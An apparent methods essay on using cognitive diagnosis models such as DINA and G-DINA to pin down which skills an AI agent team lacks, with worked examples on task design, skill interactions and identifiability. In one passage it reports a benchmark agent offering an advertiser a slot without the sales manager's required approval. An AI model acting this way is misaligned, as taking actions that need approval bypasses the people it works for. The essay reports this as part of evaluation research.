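DINA's "and" rule suits work in which every step has to succeed, which is why Liu, Xu and Gu chose the model for multi-step mathematics problems. In a team, however, one agent can make up for another's weakness. If the planner forgets the date check but the searcher always looks at the calendar anyway, the team can pass Hall without the planning skill, and DINA can count that pass only as a guess. Other models combine skills by looser rules, but a looser rule does not fix a poor list of skills. Le and colleagues found that DINA fitted two of their three physics tests adequately and the third badly,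 and that fitting the more general G-DINA model did not solve the problem. They thought the likely cause was that they had applied their four skills to a test written without those skills in mind.

DINA also gives every configuration that lacks a required skill the same chance of passing, no matter which or how many it lacks. That is doubtful for Hall. A team that never checks the calendar can pass only by luck, but a team with poor belief tracking may pass fairly often, because its old notes about the hall are usually still correct. Suppose that teams lacking only belief tracking pass Hall 40 percent of the time, and teams lacking anything else pass 10 percent. After a single failure, the probability that belief tracking is missing is 0.31, compared with 0.40 each for planning and communication. DINA would give all three a probability of 0.37.

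DINA treats each skill as either present or absent, but some models allow for partial mastery. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* gives each person a score between 0 and 1 for each skill. *SkillEval* does the same for language models and also gives each question a difficulty for each skill, so a language model can have enough of a skill for one question but too little for another.

Giving a skill a single column in the Q-matrix also implies that a configuration with that skill has it in every task. Communication includes both sending facts that a teammate needs and keeping quiet about confidential ones, and an agent can be good at one but poor at the other. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed AI agents in simulated organisations for a working day, with coworkers played by language models, and graded the agents on 566 checks of what they had to do or avoid.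 Giving the agents more reasoning effort reduced failures to act by 30 percent but failures to hold back by only 10 percent. Models' scores for keeping confidences had a correlation of only 0.30 with a broad index of general capability, compared with 0.87 for their scores on all other checks. A single communication column would combine these two abilities, so the diagnosis would depend on which kind of task was more common in the test.

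DINA also assumes that the profile stays the same over time, which may not hold for teams that keep notes between runs. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) and *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026) relax this assumption by giving each student a separate profile at each time point. Both still use the DINA formula within each time point.

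Multiplying the factors for different tasks assumes local independence, which means that once the profile is known, failing one task doesn't change the chance of failing another. Shared causes violate this assumption. Suppose a configuration fails three different relay tasks. With slip and guess rates of 0.1, each failure divides the odds that it can communicate by 9, and the probability that communication is missing rises from 0.20 to more than 0.99. But if one web page was down during all three runs, the failures count as only one piece of evidence, and the probability should be no higher than 0.69. The model doesn't account for the shared cause, so it would still give the higher figure. Tasks that use the same document or the same misleading wording can lead to the same error.

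The likelihood is also a product over configurations, which treats each one as an independent draw from a population. De la Torre assumes randomly sampled students, but agent configurations are often variations on a few underlying models. Ten teams that differ only in one prompt may well fail the same tasks for the same reason, and an analyst who treats them as independent will underestimate how uncertain the slip and guess rates are.

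### What a slip means for an agent

Le and colleagues describe a student's slip as the result of carelessness, distraction or error. Junker and Sijtsma were more sceptical about the name, because they thought real slipping and guessing might be the least important reasons for unexpected results. The other possible reasons they gave were a badly worded task, a wrong Q-matrix, test-takers who solve the task in a different way, and a model that does not fit.

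Agents do slip in something like the literal sense, because a language model usually picks each word, or part of a word, partly at random. In one of Barres and colleagues' tasks, the agent works as a television programming director and may not offer an advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed. The best agent they tested, Astra 6.2, passed every check in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered the slot without approval. DINA allows two explanations: the agent has the skill and slipped twice, or it lacks the skill and guessed right once. If the slip and guess rates are both 0.1, the second is nine times as probable as the first, before accounting for how common the skill is. DINA cannot represent a third possibility, that the agent has an unstable grasp of the rule and follows it about a third of the time.

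Chance does not explain all of an agent's failures, though. Across the 100 tasks, Astra 6.2 passed 68.2 percent of single runs. With that same chance of passing every task, it would have solved about 97 percent of them at least once in three runs and 32 percent all three times. The actual figures were 84.0 and 50.0 percent. The agent's reliability therefore varies a great deal by task, and it nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which gives partial credit, found both a chance failure and a steady one on a single task, an expense claim. A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three. With only one run from each model, an analyst could not have distinguished the two kinds of failure.

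Engineers can remove some of the randomness by setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable next word, but this does not eliminate slips. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested this setting on agents that operate a desktop computer. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a Qwen model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that results still varied at temperature 0, because the software that runs the models is not fully deterministic. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to follow different strategies. An agent's slip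 may therefore begin as a small difference near the start of the run and look like a planning error by the end.

Some apparent slips result from unclear task instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state clearly what the scoring program would check, without giving away the solution. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent for an agent based on GPT-5, and from 61.2 to 67.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a DINA model fitted to the results from before the rewrite, many of the failures caused by unclear wording would have appeared as slips or missing skills.

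A high slip rate can also mean that a required skill is missing from the Q-matrix. De la Torre's fraction data contain a likely example. The problems 3/4 − 3/8 and 6/7 − 4/7 have the same Q-matrix row, which lists only basic fraction subtraction, but their estimated slip rates are 0.28 and 0.04. The first problem also requires finding a common denominator, which is not among the five listed skills. De la Torre does not comment on the gap, but a missing column could explain it. In *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, Rupp and Templin (2008) found that deleting a required skill from a task's row made that task's estimated slip rate too high.

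For an agent team, the missing column might be tool use. Suppose Hall also requires the searcher to operate a web search tool, and only 70 percent of the configurations with the three listed skills can do so. Configurations that can use the tool pass Hall 90 percent of the time, and the others pass 10 percent of the time. The overall pass rate is 66 percent, so the model estimates a slip rate of 0.34, although each configuration's true failure rate is either 0.10 or 0.90. An engineer who takes the failures for bad luck would run the task again instead of repairing the search tool. The engineer can find out whether the failures are bad luck by checking whether the same configurations keep failing Hall.

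A low slip rate does not prove that the list of skills is complete. If every task that requires communication also requires web search, a configuration that cannot search will fail all of them. The model can fit this pattern with few slips by marking communication as missing. The communication column would then stand for communication and tool use together, and the engineer might rewrite message prompts for agents that already communicate well.

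Guesses need the same caution. De la Torre notes that a "guess" includes solving a task by a method that the Q-matrix does not list, which would work again next time. Rupp and Templin found that if the Q-matrix lists a skill that a task does not need, the task's estimated guess rate is too high. With agents, a lenient grader can also raise the estimated guess rate. When Barres and colleagues asked five language models to grade runs without the tasks' specific checks, four of the models missed more than half of the failed runs. With such a grader, DINA would treat many undetected failures as lucky passes, or as evidence of skills that the team does not have.

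## How skills combine within a task and across team members

DINA's single guess rate is too coarse when a team can do part of the work without some of the skills. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) replaced DINA with the more general G-DINA model for a physics test because DINA's all-skills rule was too restrictive. For an agent team, the question is both how skills combine within a task and how members' abilities combine into the team's ability.

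### The G-DINA formula and its special cases

The general model comes from de la Torre (2011), in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*. It writes the pass rate for each combination of required skills as a sum of effects. For a task that requires skills 1 and 2,

P(pass) = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₁₂α₁α₂

As before, α₁ and α₂ are 1 if the configuration has the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The intercept δ₀ is the pass rate with neither skill. The *main effects* δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes that each skill makes on its own, and the *interaction* δ₁₂ is whatever having both skills adds to, or takes away from, the sum of the separate changes. A task with three skills has an intercept, three main effects, an interaction for each of the three pairs and one interaction for all three together:

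P(pass) = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₃α₃ + δ₁₂α₁α₂ + δ₁₃α₁α₃ + δ₂₃α₂α₃ + δ₁₂₃α₁α₂α₃

Analysts usually assume that the main effects are not negative, but interactions can be (*Hypothesis Testing for Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, 2021). A negative interaction means that the skills partly substitute for each other.

Several simpler models follow from G-DINA when the analyst fixes some of the effects:

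| Model | Rule | Restriction for a two-skill task | Parameters with 2 skills | With 3 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | All required skills are necessary | δ₁ = δ₂ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DINO | Any one required skill is enough | δ₁ = δ₂ = −δ₁₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Additive | Each skill adds a fixed amount | δ₁₂ = 0 | 3 | 4 |
| G-DINA | None | None | 4 | 8 |

In DINA, δ₀ is the guess rate *g* and the interaction is 1 − *s* − *g*, so the pass rate rises only when the last missing skill is in place. The "O" in DINO stands for an "or" gate. *Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2021) defines DINO's ideal response as 1 if the configuration has at least one of the required skills. Either skill alone raises the pass rate by the full amount, and the second adds nothing because the negative interaction cancels its main effect.

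An analyst can also treat a DINO task as a DINA task by swapping the ones and zeros for both skills and results. This works because, luck aside, a configuration fails a DINO task only if it lacks *all* the required skills, which is an "and" rule about missing skills. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (Gu and Xu, 2018) uses this duality to extend its theorem about DINA to DINO.

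### A worked example with two skills

Suppose the evaluator adds a task called Reprice to the test. Every agent has a ready-made plan, and the writer must quote the current price of a hall. The searcher is supposed to report price changes, but any agent can open the web page with the prices. The price changes halfway through the run. The task requires communication and belief tracking, and the pass rates are as follows:

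| Communication | Belief tracking | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

A team with only communication does badly because the writer receives the report but keeps quoting the old price. With only belief tracking, a team passes half the time, because the writer tracks whether its price may be out of date and sometimes opens the page itself.

The effects follow by subtraction:

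- Intercept: 0.1
- Main effect of communication: 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1
- Main effect of belief tracking: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4
- Interaction: 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3

How much blame to assign to a missing skill depends on which skill is missing. Restoring belief tracking to a configuration that lacks only that skill raises the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.9. This gain of 0.7 is the main effect of belief tracking plus the interaction. Restoring communication to a configuration that lacks only communication raises the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4.

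The gain from restoring a skill depends on which other skills are missing. In a configuration with neither communication nor belief tracking, restoring communication alone gains 0.1 and restoring belief tracking alone gains 0.4. Restoring both gains 0.8, which is 0.3 more than the sum of the separate gains. An engineer who repairs communication first would see almost no improvement and might wrongly conclude that communication didn't matter.

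DINA would hide all of this. Suppose again that each skill is present in 80 percent of configurations, independently of the other. DINA would merge the three lower pass rates into a single guess rate of about 0.32, their average weighted by how common each profile is. After one failed run of Reprice, and with no other evidence, the two models lead to different decisions:

| After one failure on Reprice | G-DINA | DINA |
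|---|---|---|
| Probability that belief tracking is missing | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Probability that communication is missing | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Expected gain from restoring belief tracking | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Expected gain from restoring communication | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Repairing a skill that was already present adds nothing to the expected gain. Under DINA, the engineer has no reason to prefer one repair over the other. Under G-DINA, repairing belief tracking has nearly three times the expected gain of the other repair, partly because belief tracking is more likely to be missing and partly because its absence does more damage.

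These gains are predictions about repairs, but the pass rates come from comparing different configurations. If the configurations that track beliefs well also run on stronger models, part of the 0.7 is due to those models, and a better prompt for the writer would gain less than predicted.

### Choosing a rule for each task

The analyst can use different rules for different tasks. Schedule needs only one skill, so all four models are equivalent for it, while Hall might follow DINA and Reprice might need G-DINA. Analysts usually fit G-DINA to every task, then check whether a simpler rule fits each one nearly as well.

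A *Wald test* makes this check by comparing the departure from the simpler rule with the uncertainty of the estimates. For a two-skill task, the additive rule requires the interaction to be zero, so the test statistic is

W = (estimated interaction ÷ its standard error)²

Suppose the evaluator has 50 configurations with each of the four profiles, knows the profiles for certain, and runs Reprice once with each configuration. If the observed pass rates match those in the example, the interaction of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.11 and W is 7.6. This exceeds 3.84, the usual cut-off at the 5 percent level, so the analyst rejects the additive rule. With 20 configurations of each kind, W is only 3.1, so the analyst does not reject the rule, even though it is just as wrong. In practice the profiles are also estimates, which adds uncertainty.

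A rule with several restrictions needs the matrix form of the same calculation:

W = (Rp)ᵀ (RVRᵀ)⁻¹ (Rp)

Here *p* lists the task's estimated pass rates, V holds their variances and covariances, and each row of R encodes one restriction. Under DINA, the three lower pass rates of a two-skill task must all be equal, which gives two restrictions. A three-skill task has six. The analyst compares W with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions.

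Often more than one simple rule survives testing. The tutorial page *Item-level Relative Fit measures (Cont'd)* shows that the R package GDINA then picks the rule with the largest p-value above 0.05, after correcting for multiple tests. This is a convention and does not prove that the chosen rule is correct, since a large p-value can also come from having too little data to reject any rule.

An alternative is the likelihood-ratio test, which doubles the difference in log-likelihood between G-DINA and a version that uses the simpler rule on one task. The standard version requires refitting the model to the whole test for every task and rule, so *Two-Step Likelihood Ratio Test for Item-Level Model Comparison in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* proposes an approximation that fits G-DINA only once. In one of the largest simulated conditions, the approximation took 1.6 seconds instead of 475. The simulations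 covered 500 to 2,000 test-takers and 30 or 60 tasks. When having all the required skills raised the pass rate by at least 0.6, all three tests (the Wald test, the standard likelihood-ratio test and the approximation) detected a wrong rule more than 80 percent of the time. At a difference of exactly 0.6, however, the Wald test rejected correct rules too often with 500 and 1,000 test-takers. An agent evaluator is likely to have far fewer than 500 configurations.

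Some rules are also too similar to tell apart. Besides the additive model in the table, some models add effects on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to multiplying pass rates. In Reprice, communication multiplies the pass rate by 2 for a team without belief tracking and by 1.8 for a team with it. The interaction, which was 0.3 on the ordinary scale, almost disappears on the logarithmic scale. Ma, Iaconangelo and de la Torre (2015), in *Model Similarity, Model Selection, and Attribute Classification*, found in simulations that the Wald test cannot distinguish among additive models of this kind. Even so, the models selected by the test assigned more test-takers to the right profile than general models did, particularly with small samples and uninformative tasks. An analyst can therefore use the selected rule to estimate profiles without assuming that it describes how the skills work together.

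Fit indices compare whole sets of rules at once. The two most common reward a high likelihood L and penalise the number of parameters *k*:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. The sample size *n* appears only in BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more test-takers. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Characterizing Mental Health Symptom Profiles* used the Wald test to replace G-DINA with one of three additive models for five questions that involved more than one attribute. Removing five parameters this way raised −2 ln L by 3.54 but lowered AIC's penalty by 10, so AIC improved by 6.46, from 20,039.12 to 20,032.66.

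AIC and BIC can also disagree. In *The Development of a Multidimensional Diagnostic Assessment With Learning Tools*, which tested mental rotation, both favoured DINA for three of the four modules. For the fourth, AIC favoured G-DINA, while BIC favoured DINO, with DINA very close behind. DINA assumes that a task requires all the skills and DINO that any one of them is enough, so the data hardly separated two opposite accounts of that module. An engineer who knows how a task works should be reluctant to set that knowledge aside because of a fit index.

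More flexible models also need more data. Hall has two parameters in DINA and eight in G-DINA, one for each skill profile, and a task with five skills would have 32 in G-DINA. Each of Hall's eight pass rates has to be estimated from configurations with that profile. If each skill is present in 80 percent of configurations, independently of the others, then among 40 configurations the evaluator can expect about 20 with all three skills, five that lack only planning, and 0.3 with none, so the estimate for the last group would be almost pure guesswork.

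### Evidence from planning in single language models

The closest evidence on how abilities combine in AI systems concerns planning, and it uses a continuous model related to these. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether planning in language models is one ability or several. They used ACPBench Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about formal planning puzzles, with 130 of each of eight types. Some types cover single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others cover the whole puzzle, such as which facts could ever become true.

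Each respondent was a language model paired with a way of running it. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and had at most 27 billion parameters. They answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or inside an agent program that let them keep notes in files. A respondent is close to what an agent evaluator would call a configuration, but with only one agent.

Huang and colleagues used item response theory. With a single ability θ and a question of difficulty *b*, the chance of a correct answer is

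P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

It is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability rises. With two abilities there are different ways to combine them. In a *compensatory* model, the abilities add up before the conversion to a probability. In a *noncompensatory* model, each ability has its own chance of success and the chances multiply:

Compensatory: P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

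Noncompensatory: P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If a respondent has θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −3, and all the difficulties are 0, the compensatory model gives a 50 percent chance of success because the strength cancels the weakness. The noncompensatory model, a graded version of DINA's "and" rule, gives 0.95 × 0.05, or less than 5 percent.

The published fit table, without the three- and four-ability compensatory models, is as follows:

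| Abilities | Combination | Held-out error | Held-out accuracy | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.3571 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| 2 | Compensatory | 0.3528 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| 2 | Noncompensatory | 0.3249 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | Noncompensatory | 0.3208 | 86.2% | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | Noncompensatory | 0.3194 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that planning consists of two noncompensatory abilities, meaning that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. The two abilities are operational reasoning, which is about the effects of single steps, and structural enumeration, which is about what is possible in the puzzle as a whole. The model with these two abilities has the lowest AIC and BIC. It also achieves 85 percent of the improvement that a model with four abilities achieves in held-out error, which is the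 error in predicting answers kept out of the fitting.

The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The compensatory formula uses only the sum of the two abilities, which is a single number for each respondent. It is therefore the one-ability model with redundant parameters, and could do little better than that model. A real alternative would weight the two abilities separately for each question, so that strength in one could offset weakness in the other more on some questions than on others. Huang and colleagues did not report such a model, so the table does not show that the abilities can't compensate for each other.

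The BIC result also depends on whether the sample size counts models or respondents. The comparison uses 27 respondents, from nine models under three conditions, but the gap between the published AIC and BIC values corresponds to a sample size of nine. With *n* = 27, BIC would favour a single ability, at about 22,660 against 23,800. Counting models is defensible, since three versions of one model are hardly independent. The held-out predictions do not depend on this choice and still favour two abilities, though the held-out answers came from the same respondents and questions as the rest, not from new models.

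Other results make the division into two abilities more credible. In a regression across all respondents, operational reasoning rose steeply with model size, while structural enumeration hardly rose (coefficients of 4.34 and 0.07). Huang and colleagues also gave a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters a computed list of everything that could become true in each puzzle. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 55 to 70 percent. When they entered the assisted model as a new respondent, its estimated structural ability went up, while its operational ability did not clearly change. But the gain was concentrated in the questions about reachable facts. On the other two structural types, accuracy went from 54 to 52 percent and from 7 to 10 percent, compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

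This is a reason to distrust a single planning column when diagnosing an agent team. A team could write a valid next step every time and still miss that no sequence of steps leads to the goal, and an engineer would repair that fault differently from invalid steps. The study doesn't show how planning combines with communication or belief tracking, or whether a teammate can supply the missing ability, because every respondent worked alone on puzzles with all the facts in the prompt. The list experiment offers a hint about teammates, because a capable teammate might do the job the list did. A complete list helped, but a partial one lowered accuracy to 37 percent, and a false one lowered it by about 23 percentage points. Incomplete help from a stronger teammate may therefore do harm.

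### One profile for the team or one for each member

So far, the skill profile has described the whole configuration. That is enough for choosing between two configurations, but it is less helpful for repairs. A team that lacks communication might have a searcher that doesn't send messages or a writer that doesn't read them, and the profile doesn't distinguish the two.

The alternative is to give each agent its own profile and add a rule that turns the members' profiles into the team's. The simplest rules are the "and" and "or" gates again, with members in place of skills. Under a *weakest-member* rule, the team has a skill only if every member has it. Under a *strongest-member* rule, one member with the skill is enough. An engineer might also use a role rule, in which planning depends on the planner, communication on everyone, and belief tracking on the writer, who gives the final answer.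 The same three agents can get a different team profile under each rule:

| | Planning | Communication | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Searcher | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Team, weakest member | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Team, strongest member | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Team, role rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The role rule looks most sensible for the hall task, where the searcher doesn't need to plan but the writer can ruin the answer by using one stale note. In a debate where all agents answer the same question, the strongest-member rule would be more natural for finding the answer, provided the others recognise it as right.

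Team results alone can't reveal the members' profiles. With three agents and three skills, there are 512 possible combinations of member profiles but only eight team profiles. Under the weakest-member rule, a team lacks a skill if any member lacks it, which is the case in seven of the eight ways three agents can have or lack that skill. Whole-team tasks can't distinguish those seven, however many times the same three agents run them.

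Swapping members can separate them. Suppose an engineer has two searchers and two writers, builds all four teams and runs Relay many times with each. The pattern of pass rates then shows how the members combine:

| Who decides the result | Searcher A, writer A | Searcher A, writer B | Searcher B, writer A | Searcher B, writer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The searcher | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The weakest member | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
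| The strongest member | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The match between them | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

This is the G-DINA calculation with two members in place of two skills. In the bottom row, no searcher or writer is weak. Each works well with one partner and badly with the other, perhaps because the pairs that work well share a message format. Member profiles combined by a fixed rule can't represent this case.

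Two student pairs in Zhan and colleagues' study are a similar case. If the estimated profiles are right, each pair lacked a skill that both partners had individually. Under both the weakest-member and strongest-member rules, those pairs would have had the skill.

### How testers of human groups separate the person from the group

Educational testers have had the same difficulty with students who work together. In *Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Assessment of Cognitive Skills*, von Davier and Halpin (2013) complained that researchers still judged the benefits of collaboration with tests designed for isolated individuals. Since then, testers have mainly used three approaches: predicting the group's result from its members, modelling each partner's influence, and controlling who the partners are.

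For the prediction approach, the testers need to know how each person performs alone. Suppose one student would solve a problem with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. Different rules then give different predictions for the pair:

| How the pair works | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Both students must solve it, independently | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| The weaker student decides | 0.50 |
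| The stronger student decides | 0.60 |
| Either solution is enough, and the pair recognises it | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 |

Suppose the stronger student in a pair succeeds 60 percent of the time alone. If the pair also succeeds 60 percent of the time, it does no better than that student. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, working together has helped more than pooling the two students' separate attempts could. Halpin and Bergner (2018), in *Psychometric Models of Small Group Collaborations*, built a model for pairs based on social combination theory, which is research on how groups turn members' contributions into a joint answer. They illustrated the model with pairs working on a twelfth-grade mathematics test.

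Agent evaluators can make the same comparison more easily, because an agent that has worked alone doesn't remember the problem when it later works in a team. But the individual baseline has to be fair. In the hall task, a writer working alone without the searcher's facts would fail for lack of information, so its solo score wouldn't measure its writing skill.

*A Dyadic IRT Model* (Gin, Sim and colleagues, 2020) models the influence of partners directly. In the model, what a person does in a pair depends on both that person's inclination to act and the partner's tendency to elicit the action. Applied to agents, this would split one observed behaviour between two causes. If a searcher reports closures in 90 percent of runs with a writer that asks questions and in 40 percent with a writer that doesn't, some of the searcher's apparent communication problem comes from the second writer. To separate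 the two influences, the evaluator must observe each agent with several partners, as in the swapping design above.

The large international assessments differed in how much they controlled the student's partner. In PISA 2015, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, each student worked with simulated teammates that followed a script, and replied to them by choosing from a list. The Assessment and Teaching of 21st Century Skills project (ATC21S) paired real students, who passed objects to each other on screen and used a chat window. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two points between a fully structured and a natural interaction. With scripted partners, all students face the same teammates, so differences in the results are easier to attribute to the student. Working with a real partner is more lifelike, but a student's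 score then depends partly on that partner.

Globerson and colleagues had 188 people each hold half-hour conversations with AI teammates, all played by one language model. The model was given the scoring criteria and steered the conversation so that the person had to show the skill being tested. To test conflict resolution, for example, it could make one teammate start a disagreement and keep it going. Steering produced significantly more evidence of the skill than letting separate AI teammates talk freely. Raters could also record that a person's message gave no evidence either way. People evaluating agents need that option too. If a search agent never found the closure notice, it had nothing to report, so giving it a 0 for communication would be a mistake.

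Pairing an agent with a steered or scripted partner is probably the most practical way to profile it, but the profile only describes how the agent works with that partner. A searcher that reports every closure to a writer that keeps asking may report none to the writer it will actually work with, so the engineer still has to run the whole team.

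## Which sets of tasks can separate the skills

An engineer who runs the whole team still has to choose the tasks. Schedule, Relay and Hall cannot distinguish all eight skill profiles, even when luck does not affect the results. The choice of tasks matters more when the analyst also has to estimate the error rates and the profile shares.

A model is *identifiable* if different parameter values always predict different results. For DINA, with slip rates s, guess rates g and profile shares p, this means that

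P(r | s, g, p) = P(r | s′, g′, p′) for every pattern of results r

only if the two sets of parameters are the same. Unlimited data would tell the analyst exactly how common each pattern is. If the model is not identifiable, several different answers still fit.

Suppose Relay is the only task that requires communication, and configurations pass it 74 percent of the time. DINA predicts this rate if 80 percent of configurations can communicate and the slip and guess rates are both 0.1 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). It also predicts this rate if 60 percent can communicate, the slip rate is still 0.1, and the guess rate is 0.5 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74). Testing more configurations would make the 74 percent estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

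### Three conditions for DINA

Gu and Xu proved that DINA is identifiable exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions. They assume that every profile occurs in the population and that having the required skills always raises the chance of passing.

- **Completeness:** each skill has at least one single-skill task.
- **Repetition:** at least three tasks require each skill.
- **Distinctness:** once the analyst sets aside one single-skill task for each skill, no two skills have the same column in the rest of the Q-matrix. For any two skills, some remaining task must require one but not the other.

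Completeness matters because DINA gives no credit for having only some of the required skills. If every task that requires belief tracking also requires planning or communication, a team without those two skills does just as badly on these tasks with belief tracking as without it. Teams with the profiles (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then have the same predicted results, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't separate them. For a test with 20 tasks and three skills, one of which had no single-skill task, Gu and Xu constructed two alternative Q-matrices with different profile shares. The original and both alternatives gave the same probability, up to rounding error, for each of the roughly one million possible patterns of results.

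Many real tests are incomplete in this way. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* (Gu and Xu, 2018) examined two forms of the TOEFL reading test with about 40 questions each. Neither form had a question that required only the skill of synthesising and organising information. Under DINA, one form could separate the 16 possible skill profiles into only 14 groups, and the other into only 12.

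The loss can be tolerable. One of their examples has five tasks, with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The analyst can recover every slip and guess rate and the share of every profile except (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for which they can recover only the combined share. If the columns are planning, communication and belief tracking, the engineer can't tell whether a team that lacks planning and communication also lacks belief tracking, but that team needs the first two skills repaired anyway.

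When a single skill is repeated across two tasks, there are four possible patterns of results. Their frequencies add up to 1, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: two slip rates, two guess rates and the share of configurations with the skill. With three tasks, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

But having enough numbers does not guarantee that a model is identifiable. Schedule, Relay, Update and Hall provide 15 independent numbers for DINA's 15 unknowns, but each skill is required by only two of these tasks, so the model is not identifiable.

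### Why more full-team tasks do not help

Distinctness is the least obvious condition, and it rules out a natural design with one single-skill task for each skill and many realistic tasks that require all three. Under DINA, the realistic tasks only separate configurations with all three skills from those missing at least one. They don't show which skill is missing, so the analyst has to learn that from a single task per skill, and a pass on that task could be a guess.

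Gu and Xu demonstrated the problem with two skills, called A and B here. They simulated 100,000 respondents taking one task that required only A, one that required only B, and eight that required both. All the true slip and guess rates were 0.2. They fitted DINA, then solved for another set of parameters that fitted equally well:

| | Original estimates | Alternative estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 10.4% | 10.4% |
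| Only A | 39.8% | 29.6% |
| Only B | 29.9% | 40.2% |
| Both skills | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Guess rate on the A task | 0.199 | 0.321 |
| Guess rate on the B task | 0.201 | 0.046 |
| Log-likelihood | −571,659.1708 | −571,659.1708 |

The paper appears to swap the labels on the original estimates for "only A" and "only B", and the table corrects this. With the printed labels, the two sets of estimates would predict different pass rates on the single-skill tasks.

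A diagnosis can reverse depending on which of these estimates the software returns. A respondent might pass both single-skill tasks but do so badly on the other eight that they must lack at least one skill. The original estimates then give a 59 percent probability that B is missing and a 45 percent probability that A is. The alternative estimates give 11 percent for B and 91 percent for A, so an engineer using them would repair A instead of B.

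Tasks that require two of the three skills solve the problem because they divide the incomplete profiles in different ways. A team that lacks only communication should pass a task requiring planning and belief tracking, while a team that lacks only planning should fail it. For three skills, the conditions give these verdicts:

| Set of tasks | Completeness | Repetition | Distinctness | Identifiable? |
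|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of full-team tasks | No | Yes, with three or more | Does not apply | No |
| Three single-skill tasks and Hall | Yes | No | No | No |
| Three single-skill and three full-team tasks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Three single-skill and three two-skill tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nine single-skill tasks, three for each skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With full-team tasks alone, seven of the eight profiles predict the same results, so the analyst can at best estimate how many configurations have all three skills. Nine single-skill tasks identify the model but provide no evidence about how the skills combine.

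The six-task design that passes looks like this:

| Task | Planning | Communication | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Update | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A planning and communication task | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A planning and belief task | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reprice, treated as a DINA task | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last three rows, the columns are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are all different. Gu and Xu simulated this Q-matrix with slip and guess rates of 0.2 and equally common profiles. As the number of respondents rose from 400 to 2,000, the mean squared errors of the estimates fell to about a fifth.

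Hall can replace any one of the two-skill tasks. An evaluator who already has Schedule, Relay, Update, Reprice and Hall therefore needs only one more task, which must require planning and exactly one other skill.

### The smallest number of tasks

For K skills, Gu and Xu give the minimum number of tasks as

K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives six tasks for three skills. Older results for general latent class models required 2K + 1 tasks, so for eight skills the number falls from 17 to 12.

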